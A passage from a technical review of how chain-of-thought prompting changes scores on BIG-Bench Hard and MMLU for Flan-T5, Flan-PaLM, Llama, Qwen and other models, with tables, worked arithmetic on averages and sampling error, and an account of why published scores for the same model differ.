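| Object counting | −2.4 | −11.6 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −16.8 |
| Hyperbaton | −52.0 | −8.8 | −16.4 | +1.2 | −18.4 |
| Snarks | −37.0 | +3.4 | −5.1 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
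| Movie recommendation | −22.8 | −7.2 | −13.6 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Ruin names | −12.4 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −13.6 | +0.8 |

Many of the losses at 80 million parameters are probably parse failures. With CoT prompting, the model's score on hyperbaton fell from 65.2 to 13.2 percent, although guessing between the two options would score about 50. Its score on disambiguation QA fell from 31.2 to 2.0 percent, while its score on navigate stayed at 58.0, so the model evidently produces readable CoT answers on some tasks but hardly any on others.

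On the task of tracking three shuffled objects, every size of Flan-T5 scored between 24.8 and 33.6 percent with both methods. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so there is no sign that these models can track the objects. In the PaLM family, this ability appears only at the largest size. With CoT, Flan-PaLM scored 29.6 percent at 62 billion parameters and 71.6 percent at 540 billion.

Flan-T5 solved many of the logical deduction questions, but it did better when it answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning first. On the three-object version, its direct score rose from 30.8 percent at 80 million parameters to 76.0 percent at 11 billion, as high as Qwen's zero-shot score. Its CoT score reached only 58.8 percent, so the written steps were not reliable enough to improve on the direct answers.

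Object counting is an even clearer example, because adding up a list one item at a time looks ideal for written reasoning. CoT raised Llama's score from 41 to 80 percent but lowered Flan-T5's from 50.8 to 34.0 percent, even though Flan-T5 scored higher than Llama when answering directly. CoT helps with a simple procedure only if the model can carry it out in writing.

On hyperbaton, CoT lowered the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5's accuracy to 53.2 percent, close to guessing. Adjective order may be another rule that a model can follow but not put into words. Larger models seem better able to apply it in written reasoning, since CoT raised the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's accuracy from 67.6 to 88.8 percent.

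### Losses on ruin names and movie recommendation

In movie recommendation, the model picks a film similar to four others. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that neither this task nor ruin names needs steps that build on each other. The model mainly has to recognise the right option, and writing about the options may lead it to drop a good first choice. They compare this with findings that deliberation can make people worse at recognising things.

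Their own evidence is limited. Llama's losses of 10 and 9 points exceed the 7-point standard, but Qwen's losses of 6 and 3 do not. The larger models that Zhou and colleagues list, including OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-003, provide a further check. These are few-shot scores in percent.

| Model | Ruin names, direct | Ruin names, CoT | Movies, direct | Movies, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
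| PaLM, 540 billion | 76.0 | 61.6 | 87.2 | 92.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 81.2 | 68.0 | 85.6 | 82.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |

The explanation fits ruin names well, because all three models lost at least 13 points there. It fits movie recommendation less well, since two of the three improved. Flan-T5 adds little to either case. On ruin names, its 11-billion-parameter version lost 2.8 points without exemplars and gained 0.8 with them, both well within the margin of error.

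### One average, opposite effects

The difference between models is easier to see when the tasks are divided into Cohen and Cohen's algorithmic and language groups. The table gives the mean CoT gain in each group, calculated from the task scores with each version of a puzzle counted separately.

| Model | Exemplars | Algorithmic tasks (points) | Language tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | none | −1.7 | −5.6 |
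| Flan-T5, 11 billion | three | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | three | −0.7 | −5.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | three | +13.1 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | +28.6 | +11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | +32.7 | +11.8 |

CoT does better on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks in every row, although for Flan-T5 this only means a smaller loss, and with exemplars the difference is about one point. Much of the language gain for Llama and Qwen comes from two tasks that involve lookup and counting, penguins in a table and reasoning about colored objects. Without them, the gain falls to about 6 points for both models.

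Even within a group, the mean can conceal very large effects on individual tasks. CoT lowered the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's average score on BIG-Bench Hard by 2.6 points, but it raised the model's score on web of lies from 48.4 to 92.0 percent and lowered its score on disambiguation QA from 69.2 to 39.2 percent.

The average also depends on how many tasks of each kind a benchmark contains. Suppose a model gains 30 points on every algorithmic task and loses 10 on every recognition task, roughly as Llama does on shuffled objects and ruin names. If s is the share of algorithmic tasks, then

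**average gain = 30 × s − 10 × (1 − s)**

For a benchmark of 20 tasks, this gives:

- With 10 algorithmic tasks, the average gain is 10 points.
- With five, the gains and losses cancel out and the average is zero.
- With two, the average is a loss of 6 points.

The model and its answers to each kind of question are the same in all three cases. Only the selection of tasks has changed.

Real averages on BIG-Bench Hard vary for the same reason, though usually by less. Counting logical deduction and shuffled objects as one task each would reduce Flan-T5's few-shot loss from 4.0 to 3.6 points. Mehrafarin and Konstas left out Dyck languages, word sorting and formal fallacies because they could not reliably extract answers after altering the hidden states. They also left out salient translation error detection because the models often wrote no chain. CoT helped the largest Flan-PaLM little or not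 at all on these four tasks, and leaving them out would raise its average gain by about two points. Their omission may also make the averages for Llama and Qwen somewhat high.

A problem with a single task can also shift the average. In Zhou and colleagues' task scores, the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM scores 0.0 percent on geometric shapes with CoT and 37.6 percent with direct answers. Its CoT average is 62.0 percent in those results but 63.7 percent in their main results. A CoT score of about 45 percent on geometric shapes would account for the whole difference.

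## MMLU: knowledge questions and calculation questions

Most MMLU questions test knowledge, and writing out steps helps little when the model only has to recall one fact. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helps more on calculation questions, but only if the model calculates well, and these questions are only about a tenth of the benchmark. Flan-T5 calculates badly, so it had no gains in mathematics to offset its losses in other subjects.

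### Recall, elimination and calculation

Three invented questions in the style of MMLU show how much work there is for written steps to do:

- Recall: Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) spleen (D) kidney
- Elimination: A portrait was painted in Venice in 1520. Who could have painted it? (A) Giotto (B) Rembrandt (C) Titian (D) Monet
- Calculation: A shop cuts the price of a 40-dollar coat by 25 percent, then adds 10 percent tax. What does the customer pay, in dollars? (A) 30 (B) 33 (C) 34 (D) 36

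A model that has learned to connect insulin with the pancreas can answer the first question in a single pass. If it hasn't, it has no earlier result to build on, and whatever it writes about the organs may be made up.

The second question needs a rough date for each painter. Writing the dates down lets the model compare them with 1520, but one wrong date can rule out the right painter. A model that answers directly may pick Titian because it associates him with Venice.

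In the third question, the tax depends on the reduced price, so the model has to calculate that price (30 dollars) before it can calculate the total (33 dollars). Writing out the steps helps most with problems like this, where one step depends on the result of another.

Questions often combine these demands. A medical question may describe a patient's symptoms and require the model to recall several diseases and rule out three of them. A subject's name is therefore only a rough guide to what its questions require.

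### The equals-sign test

Sprague and colleagues tried to predict which wrong direct answers CoT would correct. They trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions and the models' CoT replies, and found that the equals sign alone predicted this as well as the whole classifier did. They then split the MMLU questions into those where the question or the reply contained "=" and those where neither did, and compared CoT's gains in the two groups.

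"To CoT or not to CoT?" attributes as much as 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU to questions with an equals sign in its summary. In its detailed results for 14 models, that share ranges from 9.8 to 100 percent, with a median of about 62 percent. The share is 100 percent for Qwen 2 7B, whose accuracy on the other questions fell slightly with CoT.

The table shows six of the models. The last two columns give the gain within each group of questions, calculated from the published figures as the group's contribution to the total gain divided by its share of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, questions with an equals sign contributed 2.9 points and made up 9.6 percent of the total, so their gain was 2.9 / 0.096, or about 30 points. The GSM8K column gives each model's few-shot CoT accuracy, as a measure of how well it calculates.

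| Model | GSM8K with CoT (%) | MMLU gain (points) | Share of gain from "=" (%) | Gain among questions with "=" | Gain among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2 | 4.1 | 28.6 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 30 | 3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 87.6 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 31 | −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.2 | 2.6 | 78.5 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.1 | 1.9 | 94.0 | 17 | 0 |

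The three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that calculate well gained 20 to 31 points on questions with an equals sign and almost nothing on the rest. Llama 2 7B, which calculates badly, gained about the same on both groups. Llama 3.1 70B gained less than Llama 3.1 8B, probably because it could already answer more of these questions directly.

The 94 percent for Llama 3.1 70B is a share of a total gain of only 1.9 points. With totals this small, a few questions can change the percentage a great deal.

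The gains are small but mostly not due to chance. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets covering knowledge, common sense and everyday reasoning, with a strict threshold for significance. They found 59 significant gains, of which 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, out of a possible 28 for those two benchmarks. Kurtulush found MMLU gains of a similar size for newer models, from 2.4 to 4.6 points.

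### What the sign detects and misses

An equals sign usually marks an equation, so it picks out most algebra, physics and finance problems. It misses calculations written in words, such as "a quarter of 40 is 10, which leaves 30", and logic puzzles that need several steps but no numbers. It also picks up questions that need no calculation, such as one about a line of code that contains the sign.

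The more serious problem is that a question's group depends partly on the model's reply. The coat question contains no equals sign, so it enters the first group only if the model writes something like "40 × 0.75 = 30". The groups therefore differ between models, and the first contains between 8.3 and 10.9 percent of MMLU questions. A model may also be more likely to write an equation when it has understood the problem, which would make CoT look more helpful in this group than it is on calculation questions as a whole.

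For the same reason, users cannot use the test to decide in advance whether to ask for reasoning, since they have to generate the reasoning to apply it. Sorting questions by their text alone would avoid this problem, but Sprague and colleagues found that a rule worked best when it also used the reply.

Subject scores provide a partial check because they don't depend on what the model writes. In elementary mathematics, CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B from 46.8 to 88.4 percent on 378 questions. Medical genetics also had one of the largest relative drops in errors. CoT raised Llama 3.1 70B from 93 to 97 percent there, but the subject has only 100 questions, so that is a drop from seven errors to three.

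### Mathematics and knowledge subjects in the Flan models

Zhou and colleagues list direct and CoT scores for every MMLU subject. They used the validation set, which has only about 1,500 questions, instead of the much larger test set. The question counts below are inferred from the spacing between scores. For instance, the elementary mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests 41 questions.

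| Subject | Questions | Flan-T5, 11 billion (%) | Flan-PaLM, 62 billion (%) | Flan-PaLM, 540 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 41 | 48.8 → 36.6 | 41.5 → 61.0 | 58.5 → 70.7 |
| High school psychology | 60 | 86.7 → 78.3 | 88.3 → 85.0 | 93.3 → 93.3 |
| Professional law | 170 | 35.9 → 32.9 | 45.3 → 32.4 | 60.6 → 54.7 |
| Moral scenarios | 100 | 37.0 → 32.0 | 22.0 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 71.0 |

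In elementary mathematics, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was more accurate than the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM with direct answers, but far less accurate with CoT. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had the same direct score as Flan-T5, 48.8 percent, and reached 75.6 percent with CoT. The questions suit written reasoning, but Flan-T5 could not do it reliably, which is consistent with its 16.1 percent on GSM8K in the study by Fu and colleagues.

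Flan-T5's loss of 12.2 points amounts to only five questions, and Flan-PaLM's gain of 19.5 points to eight. If CoT changed about 30 percent of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, a difference on 41 questions would have to exceed about 16 points to be distinguishable from chance. Flan-T5's loss at this model size would not meet that threshold. However, all five sizes of Flan-T5 lost between 9.7 and 19.5 points in the subject, which makes a real loss more likely, although their results are not independent because they answered the same questions.

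Many subjects in these results have only 8 to 40 questions. Flan-T5's score in college chemistry rose from 25 to 50 percent with CoT, which means it answered four questions correctly instead of two.

Combining subjects gives a steadier picture. There are 92 validation questions in abstract algebra and in elementary, high school and college mathematics together. With CoT, the number of correct answers changed as follows:

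- Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters fell from 37 to 32.
- Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 28 to 42.
- Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters rose from 37 to 50.

The smallest and the largest of these models answered equally many questions correctly without reasoning, and the largest answered 18 more with it.

Nearly all of Flan-T5's 4.7-point average loss on MMLU comes from outside mathematics, though. The four mathematics subjects together account for about 0.02 points of it, because the average weights every subject equally and gains of one question each in abstract algebra and college mathematics almost cancel the losses in the other two. The score fell from 63.6 to 42.4 percent in nutrition, for example, and from 86.4 to 63.6 percent in sociology. In subjects like these two, a model can often choose the right option without a rationale, and writing one can lead it to a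 wrong option.

Larger models can also do worse with CoT, as they did on professional law. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM dropped from 77 correct answers to 55, too large a fall to be chance under the same assumption. The untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 53.5 to 41.8 percent. Law questions often describe a dispute and ask which rule decides it. The models may have recalled a plausible but wrong rule and reasoned consistently from it, but no one has published an analysis of these replies.

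### Moral scenarios

Moral scenarios is an exception among the subjects without mathematics, because each question combines two judgements. An invented example is: "In which story does the narrator do something clearly wrong? (1) I handed in a wallet I had found. (2) I read my flatmate's diary. (A) both (B) only the first (C) only the second (D) neither." Neither judgement is difficult, but the model has to make both without confusing them and then find the option that matches the pair.

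Sprague and colleagues describe this as a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. When answering directly, the model has to solve both and match the results to an option before writing a letter. With CoT, it can write down each answer in turn and then look for the matching option.

The combination also makes errors more costly. If a model judges each story correctly with probability q, independently of the other, then

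**accuracy on the pair = q²**

A model that judges about 80 percent of single stories correctly would answer only 64 percent of the questions correctly, and one that guesses on each story would get 25 percent, which is chance. The 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's rise from 54 to 71 percent corresponds to a rise in per-story accuracy, q, from 0.73 to 0.84. The model may have made the same moral judgements and matched them to the options more reliably, so the rise does not show that its moral judgement improved.

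CoT raised the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's score by 16 points, text-davinci-003's by 22 and the largest Flan-PaLM's by 17. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so these gains are probably real. Flan-T5's 5-point loss is within the margin. As with mathematics, CoT helped on questions that can be split into steps, but only for models that could use the steps.

### MMLU-Pro

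MMLU-Pro contains far more calculation than MMLU. In the test by Sprague and colleagues, between 35 and 44 percent of its questions had an equals sign in the question or the reply, about four times the share on MMLU. The gains from CoT were also larger on MMLU-Pro for most models, ranging from 1.6 points for Llama 2 7B to 20.6 for GPT-4o mini. Questions with an equals sign accounted for at least 79 percent of the gain for every model except Mistral 7B, where they accounted for 51 percent.

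For Llama 3.1 8B, the different mix of questions is enough to explain the larger gain. On MMLU, the model gained about 30 points on questions with an equals sign and about 3 on the others. On MMLU-Pro, 35.2 percent of the questions were in the first group. If the gain within each group stayed the same, the total would be

**0.352 × 30 + 0.648 × 3 ≈ 12.5 points**

The measured gain was 12.4 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 5.5 on MMLU. The model could gain more than twice as much on MMLU-Pro without reasoning any better there. The same arithmetic does not work for every model. GPT-4o gained about 39 points on MMLU-Pro questions with an equals sign but about 23 on such questions in MMLU, perhaps because it could answer more of the easier MMLU calculations directly.

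On MMLU too, a model has to be able to calculate. An equals sign appeared in 43.6 percent of Llama 2 7B's cases, one of the highest shares, but the model gained only about 3 points on those questions.

Calculation also appears in subjects whose names don't suggest it. CoT raised Llama 3.1 70B's score in business from 44.0 to 67.8 percent, one of the largest improvements, because many of the questions involve sums of money. Some of the measured gains may be slightly too high. Sprague and colleagues left out questions for which a model gave no final answer, and with CoT prompting Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable answer to 13.1 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. If many of these were unfinished calculations, leaving them out would favour CoT.

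Models trained to reason do not necessarily write more accurate steps on MMLU-Pro. Nyandwi and colleagues found logical errors in 51.1 percent of these models' replies and 41.4 percent of instruction-tuned models' replies. The reasoning models' advantage came from recovering more often after a mistake.

### When reasoning helps a model to remember

A model may also have learned a fact that it cannot produce on demand, so writing before answering can help even when the question has only one step. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing name or date and checking whether it could supply the rest. They tested recall by asking about the fact in different words and in both directions, for example where the band Oasis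 played its first gig and which band first played at that club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order of the original text.

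This benefit may be smaller on MMLU because its questions include the answer options. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. Seeing the right answer among the options seems to reduce the need for reasoning.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off, and found two causes.

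The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with reasoning off to 26.2 percent with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, a set built from fixed templates, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. Rows of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022, but Gemini has been trained extensively to use text that comes before an answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

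The second cause is that related facts help the model find the one it needs. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct.

The same process can also produce wrong answers. When the reasoning contained an invented fact, the final answer was substantially more likely to be wrong. A model with less factual knowledge is more likely to invent facts, which may partly explain why Flan-T5 lost accuracy in knowledge subjects, although neither study tested this.

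Longer reasoning does not keep improving accuracy in the same way. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the reasoning length of 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without access to a search tool. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

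Turning reasoning on made more difference than extending it. The table gives accuracy with reasoning on and off (or at its minimum, for the GPT-5 models). Most SimpleQA questions require a single fact, while FRAMES questions often require combining several.

| Model | SimpleQA (%) | FRAMES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
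| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 8.3 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 8.6 → 18.3 |

The two small Qwen3 models did not improve on questions about single facts but doubled their scores on questions that required combining facts. Part of GPT-5's gain came from answering more questions. The prompt told it to decline when unsure, and at the minimum setting it declined 75 percent of the FRAMES questions. MMLU gives no credit for declining, so this kind of gain would be smaller there.

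Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the limit. Suppose that a fact cannot be inferred from anything else, like a stranger's birthday, and that there are m equally likely answers. If I is the amount of information about the right answer in the trained model, then however long the model reasons,

**error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m**

With 1,000 possible answers and no information, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 90 percent. With four options, the minimum is only 50 percent, although a model that guesses is wrong 75 percent of the time. The formula is therefore not very informative about multiple-choice scores, and it does not cover elimination, where a model infers the answer from other facts. It does show why reasoning cannot supply a fact that training left out.

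Training can affect how well a model recalls facts it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that asking OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. The same request did not help on the MATH problems, where three models became less accurate. The models had learned to reason about mathematics without being asked, but not to make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

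## Why published scores for the same model differ

Published direct-answer scores for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 range from 52.6 to 55.1 percent on MMLU and from 41.0 to 47.4 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Researchers tested different copies of the model, gave it different numbers of examples in the prompt, and averaged over different sets of tasks. These choices can change a score by as much as chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting does.

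### Tracing the Flan-T5 scores

The table also includes scores from *OPT-IML* (2022), which introduced instruction-tuned versions of Meta's OPT models and listed Flan-T5 for comparison. All scores are percentages.

| Source | MMLU direct | MMLU CoT | BBH direct | BBH CoT | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 52.6 | 47.9 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 5 on MMLU, 3 on BBH |
| Tay and colleagues, comparison of prompts | 55.1 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 41.4 | not stated |
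| Tay and colleagues, comparison of models | 54.5 / 53.7 | – | 45.3 | – | unclear |
| *OPT-IML* | 53.7 / 54.9 | – | 45.3 | – | 0 / 5 on MMLU, 3 on BBH |
| Kim and colleagues, 27 datasets | – | – | 41.0 | 38.6 | none |
| Kim and colleagues, 23 datasets with fixed options | – | – | 47.1 | 43.3 | none |

In each row with both BBH scores, CoT scores 2.4 to 4.0 points lower than direct answering. If the direct score comes from one row and the CoT score from another, the difference ranges from a loss of 8.5 points for CoT to a gain of 2.3.

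The MMLU scores of 52.6 and 55.1 probably come from the same questions. Zhou and colleagues used the validation set and took their exemplars from a separate "dev" set of five questions per subject. Tay and colleagues call their results "dev scores", but they almost certainly mean the validation set too, because their four scores for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM are identical to Zhou and colleagues' scores.

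The scores probably come from different copies of Flan-T5. Zhou and colleagues tuned T5 again, for 200,000 steps, to make it comparable with their mixture-of-experts models. Tay and colleagues do not say whether they ran Flan-T5 themselves or took its scores from Google's original report. The retuning is the most likely reason for the 2.5-point difference. It also affects the CoT gain on MMLU, which is −4.7 points for one copy and −6.5 for the other.

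The pair 54.5 / 53.7 is harder to interpret, because Tay and colleagues did not label the two numbers. In their text, they treat the first as a test score and the second as a dev score. But several other pairs in the same table, such as 27.3 / 34.2 for the largest OPT model, also appear in *OPT-IML*, where the first number is the zero-shot score and the second is the five-shot score. *OPT-IML* gives 53.7 as Flan-T5's zero-shot score. The 53.7 in Tay and colleagues' table could be a dev score that happens to match, or a zero-shot score mistakenly placed second instead of first.

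On BBH, the scores of 45.3 and 45.6 nearly agree. Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as 23 tasks, but their 45.6 is the mean of 27 scores, with each version of a puzzle counted separately. Their task scores give three different averages for the same answers:

- 45.6 percent over all 27 datasets
- 46.4 percent over 23 tasks, with the versions of each puzzle combined
- 50.9 percent over the 23 datasets with fixed options

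"23 tasks" can therefore have two meanings, and the scores under them differ by 4.5 points. Kim and colleagues' score of 41.0 percent covers all 27 datasets, so the number of tasks does not explain why it is 4.6 points below 45.6 percent. Kim and colleagues used no exemplars and ranked the answer options on tasks that had them, while Zhou and colleagues used three exemplars and exact match. The direct score on reasoning about colored objects was 35.6 points higher with exemplars, which alone accounts for 1.3 points of the difference. The highest figure, 47.4 percent, is the score Fu and colleagues reported for Flan-T5 before they trained it on mathematics.

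### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and later choose one to publish. Tay and colleagues chose the released Flan-UL2 checkpoint by its direct scores because CoT did worse. Anyone who measures the released model's CoT gain is therefore testing a checkpoint selected for direct answering.

This kind of selection can make CoT look worse even when training has not changed either ability. Suppose that five checkpoints are equally good, but their measured direct scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest direct score will be about 1.2 points above the true value on average. If the CoT scores vary independently, this selection does not bias them, so the measured CoT gain will be about 1.2 points too low on average. Choosing by CoT score would bias the gain upwards by the same amount if the CoT scores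 vary as much. The bias is smaller if the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

Tay and colleagues compared prompts using the checkpoint with the best average score, a rule that favours neither method. In another table, they also give results for choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately. This raised Flan-UL2's second MMLU score from 56.2 to 58.1 percent but lowered the first from 55.6 to 55.1. If their text labels the pairs correctly, the second is the dev score and the first is the test score, so the choice may have partly rewarded luck on the dev questions.

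Developers can limit this problem by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. They can also average several checkpoints from the end of training instead of choosing one, as Zhou and colleagues did for their largest mixture-of-experts model.

### Checking the printed averages

Tay and colleagues print an average of 49.9 percent for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, but its four scores give a higher figure:

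**(59.6 + 47.5 + 56.9 + 44.9) / 4 = 52.2**

The other three averages in the table are correct. The error affects the conclusion that Flan-UL2, which averages 49.1, comes close to this model, because the gap is 3.1 points rather than 0.8.

Kim and colleagues make a similar error. They report GPT-3's overall average as 38.30 percent, which is only its CoT score. The mean of its CoT and direct scores is 35.95 percent, so GPT-3 trails the larger Flan-T5 by 3.8 points instead of 1.5.

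Scores can also differ within a paper or between papers. In the main results of Zhou and colleagues, the untuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM scores 43.0 percent on BBH with CoT, but its individual task scores average 42.3. Using the lower figure reduces its CoT gain from 5.6 to 4.9 points. *OPT-IML* gives two BBH scores for 30-billion-parameter OPT models as 28.4 and 30.9, but the table by Tay and colleagues lists them as 28.0 and 30.0.

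Tay and colleagues report that Flan-UL2 beats Flan-T5 by 7.4 percent on MMLU with CoT, but this is a relative difference, equal to only 3.6 percentage points.

### Sampling error on MMLU

Even a correctly calculated average score depends on which questions are in the benchmark. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats these questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions and calculates how much the score would vary between samples.

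The MMLU validation set has about 1,540 questions. For Flan-T5's score of 52.6 percent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. On the test set, which has 14,079 questions, the margin would be about 0.8 points.

The formula assumes that every question counts equally, but the MMLU average gives every subject equal weight. Each of the eight validation questions in college chemistry moves the average by 0.22 points, while each of the 170 in professional law moves it by 0.01. Allowing for this raises the standard error to about 1.5 points and the margin to about 3.

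A comparison of two methods can be more precise than this, provided both answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for both methods, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference takes this into account:

**SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)**

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the two methods' results on individual questions. Setting r = 0 assumes the two runs used unrelated questions. If CoT changes whether the answer is correct on about 30 percent of the questions, r is about 0.4.

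If each subject has equal weight, the margin of error for the difference between CoT and direct scores on the validation set is about 4.2 points, or 3.2 if the two methods' results are paired by question. Flan-T5's 4.7-point loss with CoT exceeds both margins, Flan-UL2's 3.5-point loss exceeds only the paired one, and the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's 2.7-point loss exceeds neither. These margins depend on an assumed correlation between the two methods' results, because the published tables contain only averages and not the results on each question.

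Randomness in the model's replies adds further error. In a direct run, a tester can remove it by recording the probability of the correct letter instead of sampling an answer. That does not work for CoT, where the answer depends on the steps the model happens to write. Miller recommends sampling several replies to each question and averaging the scores. In an example where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two replies per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Sampling more replies can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

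Later work supports these recommendations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one study found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages, and another found that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

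### What "held out" means

Zhou and colleagues call MMLU and BBH "held out" because the tuning data did not include them. They call GSM8K and StrategyQA "held in" because the model trained on other questions from those datasets. *OPT-IML* makes a finer distinction between test datasets whose whole task category was kept out of training and those for which the model trained on different datasets from the same category.

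A benchmark held out of instruction tuning may still overlap with the pretraining data. The MMLU questions came from free online sources and T5's pretraining text came from the web, so that text may have included some of the questions. Memorised answers would probably help direct answering more than chain-of-thought prompting, because the model could give them without any working.

The model may also have been trained on similar questions, because the held-in data include ARC, whose school science questions resemble some MMLU questions in content and form.

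Developers can also use a held-out benchmark to make decisions about training. Longpre and colleagues used one to weight the sources of the Flan mixture, and Tay and colleagues used one to choose checkpoints. Both practices favour choices that happen to suit the benchmark, even though neither trains the model on the questions.

### Reading a single score

Suppose that the model card (the summary that developers publish with a model) for a small encoder-decoder model lists "BIG-Bench Hard: 44.0" and nothing more. A reader wants to compare it with a decoder-only model that scored 48.0 percent with CoT. The reader first needs to know:

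- whether the model answered directly or wrote out its reasoning, and whether anyone checked the replies
- how many exemplars the prompt contained
- which datasets the average covers and how much weight each has
- how the testers marked the replies, and how they treated parse failures
- whether the score belongs to the released checkpoint, and how the developers chose it
- whether the tuning data included BBH or similar tasks

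If 44.0 is a direct score, the model's CoT score is hard to infer from it. A loss like Flan-T5's would put the CoT score at 40 percent, and a gain like Llama 3.1 8B's would put it at about 65 percent. The other model's score is well above 40 and far below 65.

Suppose instead that the developers confirm that they used CoT, three exemplars, exact match and the released checkpoint, but averaged only the 23 datasets with fixed options. The other model's score covers all 27. The reader finds that the encoder-decoder model averaged 10 percent on the four missing datasets and recalculates its score:

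**(23 × 44.0 + 4 × 10.0) / 27 = 39.0**

The gap is now 9 points instead of 4. The 27 datasets have about 6,500 questions, so the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 1.7 points, even without pairing their results by question. If the other settings match, the decoder-only model is clearly more accurate with CoT on this benchmark. Determining which model gains more from CoT would also require each model's direct-answering score.

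### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both benchmarks to test small models and study prompting, as in the 2025 tests of T5Gemma and the 2026 studies by Ariel and colleagues, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, and Mehrafarin and Konstas. Developers of stronger models have partly moved to revised versions such as MMLU-Redux.

Kazemi and colleagues designed BIG-Bench Extra Hard for models whose BBH scores had become too high to tell them apart. It replaces each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests similar skills. Each new task has 200 questions, except disambiguation QA, which has 120. In the new version of shuffled objects, for example, some swaps have names, and later steps repeat them by name. In the new Dyck languages task, the model must find the first mistake in a worked solution instead of filling in the missing brackets.

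The researchers revised each task until two Gemini models, one specialised in reasoning, both scored below 70 percent. These two models may therefore score slightly lower than equally capable models that were not used to revise the tasks.

In early 2025, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8 percent on the new benchmark and the best reasoning model scored 44.8 percent. These figures are harmonic means, which give low scores more influence than an ordinary average. For a model that scores 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent, but the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10), or 18 percent. The introduction to the same paper gives the best scores as 23.9 and 54.2 percent, presumably using an ordinary average.

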